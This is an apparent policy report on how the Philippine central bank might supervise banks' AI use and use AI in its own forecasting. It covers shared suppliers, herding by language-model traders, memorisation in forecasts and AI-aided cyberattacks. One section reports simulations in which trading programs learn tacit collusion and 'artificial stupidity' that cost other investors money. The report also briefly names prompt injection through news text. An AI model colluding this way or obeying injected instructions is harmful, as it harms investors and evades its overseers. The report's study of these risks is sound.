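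In *AI and the finance sector*, the lawyer Dominguez (2026) expected in January that the BSP would make its requirements mandatory. It need not do so for all five principles. A short list of binding rules would cover most of the gap. Every bank would have to report its important AI systems and suppliers, report serious failures, and explain a refusal to any customer who asks. Small banks could afford this, and the BSP would get information that it cannot get through voluntary requests. Measures on energy use and staff training can stay voluntary.

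### Reliance on the same suppliers

Even a bank that follows every principle cannot see how many other banks depend on its supplier. Suppose ten banks each use AI to check payments for fraud, and each system is down on 1% of days, or three to four days a year. If the banks have separate suppliers whose failures are unrelated, the chance that at least five systems are down on the same day is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten share one supplier, it is 1 in 100. Each bank's system is down equally often in both cases, so no bank can detect the difference from its own records.

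The BSP could find out by combining the lists of AI systems that it asks banks to keep. The lists would have to include the supplier's own suppliers:

| Hypothetical bank | Share of payments | Software supplier | AI model inside the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Supplier 1 | Model X |
| B | 35% | Supplier 2 | Model X |
| C | 25% | Supplier 3 | Model Y |

No software supplier handles more than 40% of payments here, but a fault in Model X would affect 75% of them.

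The BIS warned in July 2026 that an attack could affect far more than one institution, because banks and payment systems depend on long chains of software and outside suppliers. The IMF has also said that AI could turn a cyberattack into a threat to the whole financial system through shared infrastructure and common suppliers.

However, a large supplier can afford better security than a small bank, so moving to one may make failures fewer but larger. Forcing banks to spread across weaker suppliers could leave customers worse off. The BSP should instead ask banks to show that they can manage without the supplier for a few days. In the fraud example, a bank might fall back on simple limits, such as holding unusually large transfers until an employee has checked them. A second supplier also helps, but only if it runs on a different model and could handle several banks switching to it at once.

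The BSP has little power over the companies that make the models, most of which are American or Chinese. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives European supervisors direct oversight of technology suppliers they designate as critical. The Philippines has a much smaller market and therefore less bargaining power, which is one reason for supervisors in the region to work together.

### Do AI traders follow the herd?

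Remolona raised another shared risk in 2024. If many traders use AI, they might all buy or sell at the same time, a pattern known as herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who both work in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models follow a crowd.

They used a game that 32 finance professionals had played in an earlier experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino. Players trade an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each player gets a private signal, which is right 70% of the time. White means the asset is probably worth 100, and blue means it is probably worth 0. Players also see the earlier trades. They state what they would do with each signal, which shows whether the signal affects their decision. A player who would buy with either signal after others have bought is herding.

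In one version of the game, everyone knows that the other players have signals, and the price adjusts fully after each trade. If the first player buys, the price rises to 70. The next player should value the asset at about 84 with a white signal and 50 with a blue one, so following the signal is always best. The professionals followed their signals in 46% of decisions and the AI models in 61%.

In the other version, there is usually no news about the asset, and its value stays at 50. When there is news, the players who receive signals know that there is, but the market maker, who sets the price, does not. The price therefore rises too slowly after a run of purchases, and players can profit by following the crowd.

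Hansen and Lee give an example in which four players had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing. The price was 62. There were three more purchases than sales, each a sign of a white signal. A blue signal cancels one of them and leaves two:

chance that the asset is worth 100 = 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

Allowing for a few players who trade without information, the asset is worth about 83 to a player with a blue signal, who should buy at a price of 62. But the model, Claude 3.7, ignored the earlier trades, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

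Hansen and Lee then told the models how to make the most profitable decision. The results below come from Hansen and Lee's 2026 update.

| Share of decisions when the price adjusts slowly | Professionals | AI models | AI models with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed the crowd | 6% | 0% | 47% |

With guidance, the models' average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 per decision. A bank or fund that uses AI for trading would want that extra profit, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to how it would set up its system. The models in the study, from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, are also old, and newer ones may notice the value of earlier trades without help.

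Herding of this kind is not always harmful, because it moves the price towards the asset's true value faster, as when depositors leave a bank that really is insolvent. But Hansen and Lee warn that it can also push the price past that value and set off less justified selling in other markets.

Another of their tests is more worrying for a supervisor. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signal in 99% of decisions. When the colours were swapped, they followed it in only 51% and did the exact opposite in 25%. The models had presumably learned from human writing that red means danger. Systems from competing companies can therefore share a mistake, and having traders use different suppliers would not remove it.

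The game leaves out the kind of herding that many supervisors fear most. Each player gets a separate signal, whereas real funds read the same news. If those funds use similar models to interpret it, they may reach the same conclusion before anyone has traded. The players also have no loans to repay, so nothing forces them to sell.

Two papers from April 2026 study whole markets of AI traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, the traders show many of the biases economists have documented in people, and they act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. The paper also finds that changing the traders' instructions can make the market steadier, and suggests that regulators could require such instructions. *Machine Spirits* concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with AI traders will produce a bubble. These findings give less reason to expect that AI will calm markets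 by being more rational than people.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Traders can also do damage by cooperating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading programs know something about an asset's value. The programs use reinforcement learning, trying different trades and repeating those that earn more. Although nobody tells them to cooperate and they cannot message each other, they learn to trade less aggressively and earn more than they would by competing. Hansen and Lee distinguish this from herding because the programs coordinate instead of imitating each other.

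A simplified example shows why holding back is more profitable. Two programs have information that a share trading at ₱50 is worth ₱60. The price rises by ₱1 for every 10,000 shares they buy, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 | ₱56.67 | ₱111,000 |
| Both hold back | 25,000 | ₱55.00 | ₱125,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 37,500 and 25,000 | ₱56.25 | ₱141,000 and ₱94,000 |

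A program that stops holding back gains about ₱16,000 once. But the other program can detect this from the unusually high price and respond by competing from then on, which costs each of them ₱14,000 in every later round. After two such rounds, the first program is worse off than if it had kept holding back. Programs can learn this from experience, communicating only through the price.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found another way for trading programs to end up with higher profits, which they call "artificial stupidity". A program tries buying heavily, loses money because of random price movements, and never tries it again. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and their profits rise without any threat of retaliation.

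This costs other investors money. In the example, sellers of a share worth ₱60 get ₱55 instead of ₱56.67, and the price reflects less of the information the programs have.

The simulation shows that collusion can arise without an agreement, but not that this is happening in real markets, where new competitors can enter and conditions change before a program can practice as long as it can in a simulation. Collusion is more likely in markets with few large traders, so the BSP might look first at how banks trade pesos and government bonds. Without an agreement, there would be no incriminating emails to find, so the BSP would have to test the programs themselves. For example, it could give each bank's system the same invented price history and check whether it competes less when a rival does. The same test could reveal herding if most of the systems sold the same bond after the same bad news.

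### Defending banks against AI-aided attacks

On 6 July 2026, less than two weeks after issuing its principles, the BSP published guidance on cyberattacks in Memorandum M-2026-034. It warned that the most advanced AI systems could find software weaknesses and carry out complex attacks with little human help. Access to these systems was still restricted, but the BSP expected criminals to obtain similar capabilities eventually, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP tells financial firms to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The same month, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, reported in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that such systems can discover large numbers of weaknesses, many of them serious.

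Faster attacks leave banks less time to repair their software. Suppose a bank installs repairs once every 30 days, so that a newly discovered weakness is equally likely to stay open for any period up to 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to exploit a weakness, a third are still open by then. If they need two days, 93% are. Even with weekly repairs, 71% would still be open after two days, so a bank also needs ways to limit the damage when attackers get in.

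Skilled criminals used to be scarce and concentrated on large targets. If AI does most of the work of an attack, a small rural bank becomes worth attacking. More money is also moving electronically. The two main Philippine transfer systems, InstaPay and PESONet, had handled ₱13.1 trillion as of May, 44% more than a year earlier, according to BitPinas' *BSP Urges Banks to Strengthen Cybersecurity Against AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

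The BSP's recommended controls begin with an up-to-date inventory of systems, because a bank cannot fix a system it does not know it has. Banks should also disconnect systems from the internet if they do not need to be on it. Staff with far-reaching access should replace passwords and texted codes with a physical security key, because an employee can be tricked into reading out a code but not the key's secret, which never leaves the device.

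The BSP also recommends using AI for defence, for instance to watch for unusual activity and speed up repairs. Until a weakness can be properly repaired, a bank can use virtual patching, which blocks attempts to exploit it before they reach the software. Banks should improve their plans for responding to an attack and keeping services running during one, according to SunStar's *Banks urged to bolster cyber defenses vs AI-driven threats*.

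The BSP probably recommended, rather than required, that banks give up passwords for such access, which means a bank can decline to follow even the most specific advice. BitPinas writes that the BSP "ordered" the change, but SunStar, drawing on a BSP press release, writes "encouraged", and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the controls recommendations.

Small banks may find the advice on defensive AI hardest to follow. At the time of the Bangkok meetings, Anthropic named unequal access to defensive tools as a risk to the banking system, along with faster attacks and shared suppliers. It also asked governments for enforceable AI rules, according to bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026). Anthropic sells AI, so it stands to gain if banks buy more for defence. Its point about access is still sound, because banks are connected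 through payment systems and a large bank has reason to care about the security of a small one.

### How the BSP checks

The BSP does have binding requirements for cybersecurity in general. Circular 1232, issued in April 2026, replaced its old rating system for banks' technology. Banks must now assess their own defences and place themselves in one of four maturity tiers. They must submit the first assessment within 60 days after the BSP releases reporting guidelines, and later ones by 31 March each year, according to RegAlert's *Circular No. 1232* (2026). Manila Bulletin's *New BSP rules force banks to check cyber risks more often* (2026) describes the aim as more frequent and rigorous assessments.

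A yearly report lets the BSP compare hundreds of institutions without visiting them all. Banks assess themselves, so their answers may be unreliable, but the BSP can check a sample. If a bank reports 1,000 devices connected to its network and a scan finds 1,100, the bank does not know about one device in eleven, whatever tier it has chosen. An examiner can also ask the bank to restore an important system from its backups and time the process.

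Banks also have a financial reason to assess their own risks honestly. In October the BSP adopted a new framework for how much capital they must hold against losses from fraud, cyberattacks and operational failures, with full implementation due in December 2027, according to *BSP revamps capital rules for banks’ fraud, cyber risks* (Ta-Asan, 2026). The BSP still needs to test banks' recovery plans, because capital helps a bank survive a theft but doesn't get a payment system running again.

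### Cooperation in the region

A criminal group or a faulty model can affect several countries in a day, and banks' associations have begun to respond. At the ASEAN Banking Council meeting in Makati City on 13 and 14 November, they agreed to develop a common baseline for governing AI. They want to reduce differences between national rules that make it harder for a bank to use the same system in several countries (Magsaysay, 2026, *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework*).

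The next phase is to produce a roadmap setting out what the associations will deliver, in what order, and who is responsible. They also agreed to share ways to defend against AI-driven attacks and hold workshops on digital fraud twice a year instead of once.

A common baseline would help a bank that operates in both Manila and Jakarta, and could give smaller countries a standard they would struggle to write alone. But the associations represent the companies that would have to follow it, so they have an interest in rules that are cheap to meet. They also cannot fine anyone, so the baseline would have little force until national supervisors adopted it. Supervisors should treat it as a minimum that each country can exceed.

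Central banks in the region have their own forum, the Executives' Meeting of East Asia-Pacific Central Banks (EMEAP). Its 11 members include the BSP and the central banks of China, Japan and Australia, and it held meetings in July 2026. EMEAP is better placed than the banking associations to deal with shared suppliers, because its members can require banks to hand over information. If each central bank compiled a table of suppliers and models like the one for banks A, B and C, EMEAP could combine them without revealing which bank uses what. Its members could then approach an important AI company together and ask for the same notice of updates and the same reports of failures. They could also warn each other about an attack within hours, which would help more than a twice-yearly workshop.

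### Signs that supervision exists only on paper

The security company Kaspersky has warned Philippine banks not to treat the new self-assessment as a compliance exercise, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Banks urged to use BSP cyber checks to improve security* (2026). Kaspersky sells security products, but the danger is real, and outsiders could check the results for signs of it. If nearly every bank rates itself in the top two tiers while fraud losses keep rising, the tiers are not measuring security. It would be just as suspicious if the BSP's own inspections never moved a bank to a lower tier.

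Human oversight can become a formality without anyone intending it. In August, Remolona said that decisions about how AI is used must remain with people, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP urges banks to manage risks as AI use expands* (2026). But a loan officer who had to review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each. The BSP could ask banks how often staff overrule the system, and add some deliberately wrong recommendations to the ones staff review. If the officer approves most of those too, the bank has no real oversight, even though a person signs off on every decision.

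The warning sign in a bank's dealings with an AI supplier is a contingency plan that nobody has tried. The bank's contract may let it leave at 30 days' notice, but it may have no employee who remembers how to check payments without the AI. Switching the system off for a few hours on a quiet Sunday would show whether staff can manage without it.

If the BSP collects every bank's list of AI systems but never combines them, it will know no more about shared suppliers than the banks do. Plabasan had suggested that new AI rules could arrive in the first half of 2025, but the principles that followed in June 2026 were voluntary. If the BSP has not published by mid-2027 how many banks follow them, or what its examiners found, banks will reasonably conclude that the minimum expectations are optional.

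## Using AI in the central bank's own forecasts

The BSP expects banks to test their AI on data the AI has not seen. It should hold itself to the same standard, because it also uses AI as a tool. The second way to read the call made in Bangkok is that central banks should plan for this use.

### What the BSP uses

By 2022 the BSP was using machine learning to nowcast regional inflation and domestic liquidity (the amount of money in the economy), according to Fintech News Philippines' *Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas Employs Machine Learning to Enhance Suptech Efforts* (2022). Nowcasts estimate the economy's present state before official statistics appear. The BSP added these nowcasts to its existing forecasting models. Reyes compared five machine-learning methods with standard statistical models in *Nowcasting domestic liquidity in the Philippines using machine learning algorithms*.

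The BSP also wanted to use news to measure sentiment. It surveys households and companies once a quarter, and Benjamin Diokno, then the governor, said a news-based index would show changes in sentiment more often, according to Philippine News Agency's *BSP to use economy-related news in policy formulation*. GMA Network reported that a program would collect articles and rate how likely each was to be positive, neutral or negative. A second index would track uncertainty about economic policy by counting how often certain words appear, alone and together, according to Bloomberg News' *Philippine Central Bank Looks to Social Media to Gauge Sentiment*.

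By October 2025 the BSP had a news-based inflation index, the policy uncertainty index and an index of supply pressures. According to Chiu, Deputy Governor Abenoja said the bank was also using machine learning and generative AI to improve forecasts and build scenarios.

Generative AI is the newest of these tools. In *Off to the next 75* (Remolona, 2024), the governor said AI promised to let the BSP digest large amounts of information quickly. A year later he said the BSP was using generative AI on "unstructured" data, meaning material such as text that does not come in rows and columns. He did not name the data or say how accurate the results were. The BSP's economists have published much more about an older method.

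### From news articles to an inflation figure

Six BSP economists built an inflation news index and tested whether it improves nowcasts. They describe the work in *Read between the headlines* (Arcin, Guliman and colleagues, 2026) and in an earlier set of slides, *Hot off the press* (Guliman, Arcin and colleagues, 2024).

1. Collect the articles. The economists took articles from the business pages of five Philippine newspapers, going back to January 2018, and kept those containing "inflation", "price" or "prices".

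2. Label some sentences. They marked 3,000 randomly chosen sentences as 1 for rising inflation, −1 for falling inflation or 0 for neither.

3. Find the words that matter. Each word gets a score, which simplifies to:

   score = log(share of "rising" sentences with the word / share of "falling" sentences with the word)

If "shortage" appeared in 4% of the rising sentences and 1% of the falling ones, its score would be log 4, which is positive, so the word would go on the "rising" list. A program then tried changes to the lists and kept those that helped the lists classify sentences better. For example, it dropped "region" and "reform", which have little to do with prices.

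4. Calculate the index. The word lists classify every sentence, and the sentences decide whether an article counts as rising or falling. For each month:

   balance = (rising articles − falling articles) / relevant articles

If 110 articles are classed as rising, 50 as falling and 40 as neutral, the balance is (110 − 50)/200, or 0.30. If the average month has a balance of 0.25, the index is 100 × 0.30/0.25 = 120.

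5. Add it to a forecasting model. The model uses only the direction of the index: 1 if it rose since last month, −1 if it fell and 0 if it did not change. Suppose past inflation alone points to 6.0% this month, and a rising index has usually meant 0.2 points more. The nowcast is then 6.2%.

The economists also tried replacing the word lists with a neural network that takes word order into account, and the resulting index moved together with the original one.

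### How accurate is the news index?

The economists trained their models on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on the 12 months of 2023. These are the average errors for national inflation, in percentage points:

| Model | Without news | With word lists | With neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard time-series model | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Machine-learning model | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

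For comparison, the average error in month-ahead forecasts that year was 0.28 points for the BSP's main models and 0.41 points for private analysts surveyed by Bloomberg.

News made almost no difference to the standard model. The error of 0.03 is so low that it is hard to believe. Official inflation figures have one decimal place, so rounding alone would put even someone who knew the exact rate off by about 0.025 points on average. A signal that can only be 1, 0 or −1 should not bring a model that close. The BSP should find out where this result came from before relying on it.

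Arcin and colleagues prefer to cite errors of 0.23 to 0.28 points, which are averages over 17 regions and the country as a whole. These would put the news models level with the BSP's main models or slightly ahead, but the BSP's 0.28 is for national inflation alone. The nowcasts also use news from the month they are estimating, which a forecaster working a month ahead does not have. The economists warn that 12 months is a short test and that national newspapers may miss regional price changes.

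The word lists classified 89.3% of the test sentences correctly, and the neural network 79.8%. But 803 of the 1,000 test sentences were about rising inflation, according to Guliman and colleagues, so a program that always answered "rising" would have scored 80.3%. The economists also chose the word lists that did best on those same sentences, so the lists will probably do worse on new articles. A measure that weights all three classes equally is more informative. On that measure, the word lists score 69.3%, the neural network 57.9% and the program that always answers "rising" about 30%. Both methods can therefore distinguish the classes to some extent, but less well than the headline figures suggest.

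A good nowcast would be useful for the few weeks each month before the official inflation figure comes out. When the Monetary Board met on 22 October 2026, the latest official figure was September's 7.2%. October's figure, 7.8%, came out two weeks later. An accurate nowcast could have shown the Board at its meeting that inflation was still rising.

In October 2025, Abenoja expected inflation to average 3.4% to 3.5% in 2026 and 2027. The BSP now expects about 6% in both years. No analysis of 2025 newspapers could have alerted the Board to the war, so none would have produced the higher forecast.

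### Can language models forecast better?

Warsh expects much more from AI. In Bangkok he said it would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts (24/7 Wall St., *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made*, 2026). "We torture data with old fashioned models," he said, but "not so long from now" central banks would have all the information in the world and new tools to distil it. *Fed chair Warsh says price stability is key* (Kurtenbach, 2026) gives the fullest version of the remark.

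*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 16 US statistics that had not yet been released. From December 2025 to early May 2026, the models searched the web and estimated each statistic every hour until its official release. The main score compares their estimates with those of the professional economists Bloomberg surveys, and gives more weight to statistics that usually move share prices. A score of zero means a model did as well as the economists. The best model, GPT-5, scored +0.004, which is a tie.

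The models beat the professionals on production and housing but did worse on demand and on inflation, which matters more to a central bank. Two measures of inflation and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. In a separate test that used the estimates to place bets, three of the four models did better than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast of GDP, but the Cleveland Fed's nowcast of inflation beat all four.

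How a bank uses a model also affects its forecasts. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared one model working alone with a team of agents based on the same model, in which one agent did the research and another checked it. The lone model scored −0.080 and the team +0.020. The lone model often departed far from the professionals' forecast and got the direction right only 38% of the time. The team was more cautious and got the direction right 54% of the time.

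Caution helps because a bold forecast in the wrong direction produces a large error. Suppose professionals expect inflation of 3.0% and it turns out to be 3.2%, an error of 0.2 points. A model that forecasts 3.3% is off by only 0.1, but one that forecasts 2.7% is off by 0.5. If a model gets the direction right half the time, its average error is 0.3, so matching the professionals' forecast would have been more accurate.

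All the models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, so the results probably understate what AI can do now. The results also come from the United States, which has far more data and commentary for models to draw on than the Philippines does.

Warsh's claim is plausible for estimates of the present. But a central bank also has to forecast a year or more ahead and estimate potential output and r\*, which nobody can check against an official figure. Better nowcasts would not settle Warsh's disagreement with Jefferson about where interest rates should go if AI raises productivity.

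### Models that have already seen the answer

Economists usually test a forecasting method on past data. For example, they give it data up to 2015, use it to forecast 2016 and compare the forecast with what happened. This test fails with a language model trained on text written in 2020, because the model may reproduce the 2016 result from that text instead of forecasting it.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, showed this with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They asked the model whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5% and told it to ignore any information from after 2010.

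| Quarter being forecast | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Up to 2010 | 97.6% |
| After 2010, but within the training data | 98.0% |
| After the training data end | 40% |

The instruction made no difference. On quarters it could not have memorised, the model did worse than a coin toss.

Hiding names and dates did not work reliably either. The economists gave GPT-4o the transcript of a furniture company's call with investors, with all names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

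Memorisation also affects text analysis, which is what the BSP uses generative AI for. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may rate a cheerful housing article from 2007 as negative. Similarly, if the BSP used a language model trained later in 2026 to score Philippine newspapers from that January, the model might treat a minor story about Iran as a sign of inflation, because its training data included the war and the rise in oil prices. The resulting index would seem to have predicted the inflation of 2026.

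The BSP's word lists are also exposed to this problem, though less so. The economists drew the labelled sentences from their whole collection of articles, which may have included some from the test year.

Revisions to official statistics add a further complication. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 could recall US inflation and unemployment fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but mixed the first published GDP figures with later revisions. A central bank has only the first figures when it decides, so a test that includes revised ones is too easy.

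*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a paper by two economists at Russia's central bank, presents a simple way to detect memorisation. The economists gave each model the same economic data twice, once with the real date and once with a date in the distant future. A model that relied only on the data would make the same forecast both times, but none of the models they tested passed.

One of their examples shows why a convincing explanation is not enough. They gave the model Kimi-K2 US growth and inflation figures from early 2005 and told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. It forecast that the Fed would raise its rate from 3% to 5% by May 2006, in steps of 0.25 points at each of eight meetings, which is what the Fed did. The model justified its forecast with sensible arguments about the Fed's behavior in the 1990s, but nothing in the answer shows whether it reasoned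 its way to 5% or recalled it from its training data.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that no test on past data can separate a model's skill from its memory. *Large Language Models* (2024) argues that economists can manage the problem by choosing the right model and research design, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a way to diagnose it. The disagreement matters a great deal to academics who study past decades. A central bank can avoid the problem more easily by testing a model on new inflation figures, which appear every month.

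### How to check a new model

Suppose a central bank is considering a language model for its inflation nowcasts. It compares the model with a simple benchmark, which assumes that inflation will be the same as last month. The average errors, in percentage points, are:

| | Before the training data end | After the training data end |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Simple benchmark | 0.5 | 0.7 |

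The second column shows that the model is 0.2 points worse than the benchmark on months it has not seen, so it adds nothing to the bank's forecasts. A bank that looked only at the first column would wrongly think the model reduced its errors by 40%.

The benchmark uses no information about later events, so the rise in its error from 0.5 to 0.7 shows that inflation became harder to predict. That explains only part of the model's decline in accuracy, because the model's error tripled.

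The bank should also score the average of the two forecasts. If the model tends to be too high when the benchmark is too low, the average could still be more accurate than either one.

It needs patience, because a few months can mislead. Suppose the monthly difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. After 12 months, the uncertainty (standard error) in the average difference is:

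0.5 / √12 = 0.14 points

A gap of 0.2 could then be due to chance. After 25 months the uncertainty falls to 0.1, so the same gap is stronger evidence of a real difference. In the meantime, the bank should keep using the benchmark, because the burden of proof is on the new model.

Updates make a model's forecasts harder to test, because a new version may have been trained on the months the bank was using as a test. And if the supplier replaces the model every six months, no version builds up 25 months of results. The bank should save each forecast, and the model version that produced it, before the official figure comes out. It can then at least judge how well always using the latest model works.

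### An outside model or one of its own?

A central bank can buy access to a company's model or run one on its own computers. According to Zhang, outside models are cheaper and quicker to introduce, but they are less transparent, restrict how the bank may use them and make it dependent on a few suppliers; an in-house model gives more control but needs expensive computers and skilled staff.

Confidentiality should sometimes decide whether the BSP uses an outside company's AI model or runs one itself. A draft of the BSP's 17 December statement would be worth a great deal to a currency trader, so staff should not send it to an outside company, even to check the grammar. The BSP could use an outside model for public text such as newspaper articles, which carries no such risk, and run a downloadable model on its own computers for drafts, bank inspection reports and unpublished statistics. An in-house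 model is also easier to test because it changes only when the BSP decides to change it.

Neither choice protects the BSP from manipulated data. In the news index example, 20 fake articles about rising prices would increase the balance from 0.30 to 80/220, or 0.36, and the index from 120 to about 145. The BSP's index is fairly safe from this because it uses established newspapers. Social media posts, which Diokno also considered, would be much easier to fake. Language models, unlike word lists, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it reads.

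### Explaining a decision based on AI

Abenoja said the BSP wants the public to understand its decisions and the reasons for them, Chiu reported. A forecast based on word lists is easy to explain, because staff can look up which articles and words made the index jump. A neural network's forecast is harder to explain. A language model will produce an explanation when asked, but as Kimi-K2's answer showed, the explanation may have little to do with how the model made the forecast.

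The BSP could deal with this by publishing its nowcast with and without AI. If the ordinary models give 7.5% and the AI raises the estimate to 7.8%, the public can see that the AI added 0.3 percentage points and judge later whether that made the estimate more accurate. The Board should also be able to justify its decision with evidence that people can check, such as transport fares or wage settlements. If the only reason for a rate increase is a number that nobody at the BSP can explain, the Board should wait for better evidence.

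### Simulated rate-setting committees

Some researchers have had language models act out the Fed's interest-rate meetings. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-stage simulation in which each AI agent plays a member of the committee. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), the agents start with different beliefs about policy. "Hawkish" agents give more weight to inflation and "dovish" ones to jobs. Each agent receives the others' decisions and can revise its own in the next round.

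*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which AI agents read economic data and the Beige Book, the Fed's collection of reports from businesses around the country, then debate the options and vote. The simulation predicted the Fed's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy, which corresponds to 15 out of 16 at eight meetings a year.

This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who always predicted that the Fed would move in the same direction as at its previous meeting would have been right 12 times out of 16. The simulation also had to get the size of the move right, which is harder. But the paper appeared a year after the last of these meetings, so the models may have learned the results in training. Predictions made before future meetings would be much better evidence.

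Even a perfect simulation of a committee would only show what it is likely to decide, and that decision may be a mistake. A perfect simulation of the Fed in the 1970s would have reproduced the decisions that let inflation rise. A simulation based on the BSP's past decisions would give the output gap almost no weight, as the BSP has.

A simulated committee could still help BSP staff prepare for a meeting. They could ask one agent to argue for raising the rate and another for holding it, then check whether either mentions a risk that the staff briefing left out. These arguments could be useful even if the model had memorised every past decision.

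### Why advice differs from delegation

At the Fed's conference on 16 November, Warsh said that "humans must be the deciders", according to Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*. One reason is that an interest-rate decision depends on values as well as forecasts. Suppose an AI system makes these forecasts, and the Board accepts them as accurate:

| | Inflation above target | Output gap | Loss, equal weights | Loss, inflation counts three times |
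|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rate | 2 points | −1% | 4 + 1 = 5 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Raise the rate | 1.5 points | −2% | 2.25 + 4 = 6.25 | 6.75 + 4 = 10.75 |

The Board should hold the rate if it gives inflation and unemployment equal weight, but raise it if it cares three times as much about inflation. Data can't determine the right weight, because it depends on how much unemployment the country should accept in return for lower inflation. If the BSP let an AI system set the rate, whoever chose the weight would be deciding that, perhaps without realising it.

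Delegating decisions to AI would also make manipulation more profitable. Traders who could run the same system would know the decision in advance, and could profit by planting news that changed it. When AI only advises, a person can still notice that something looks wrong.

Someone also has to answer for the result. Reporters and legislators can question Remolona about a mistake, and the government can eventually replace him. It would not be acceptable for him to blame the model's supplier, just as the BSP does not let a bank blame its software for unfairly refusing a loan.

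Board members who get used to following an AI's advice can gradually end up delegating the decision to it. To guard against this, each member could write down a preferred interest rate before seeing the AI's recommendation and again afterwards. If members nearly always switch to the AI's figure when their first one was different, the AI is in effect setting the rate.
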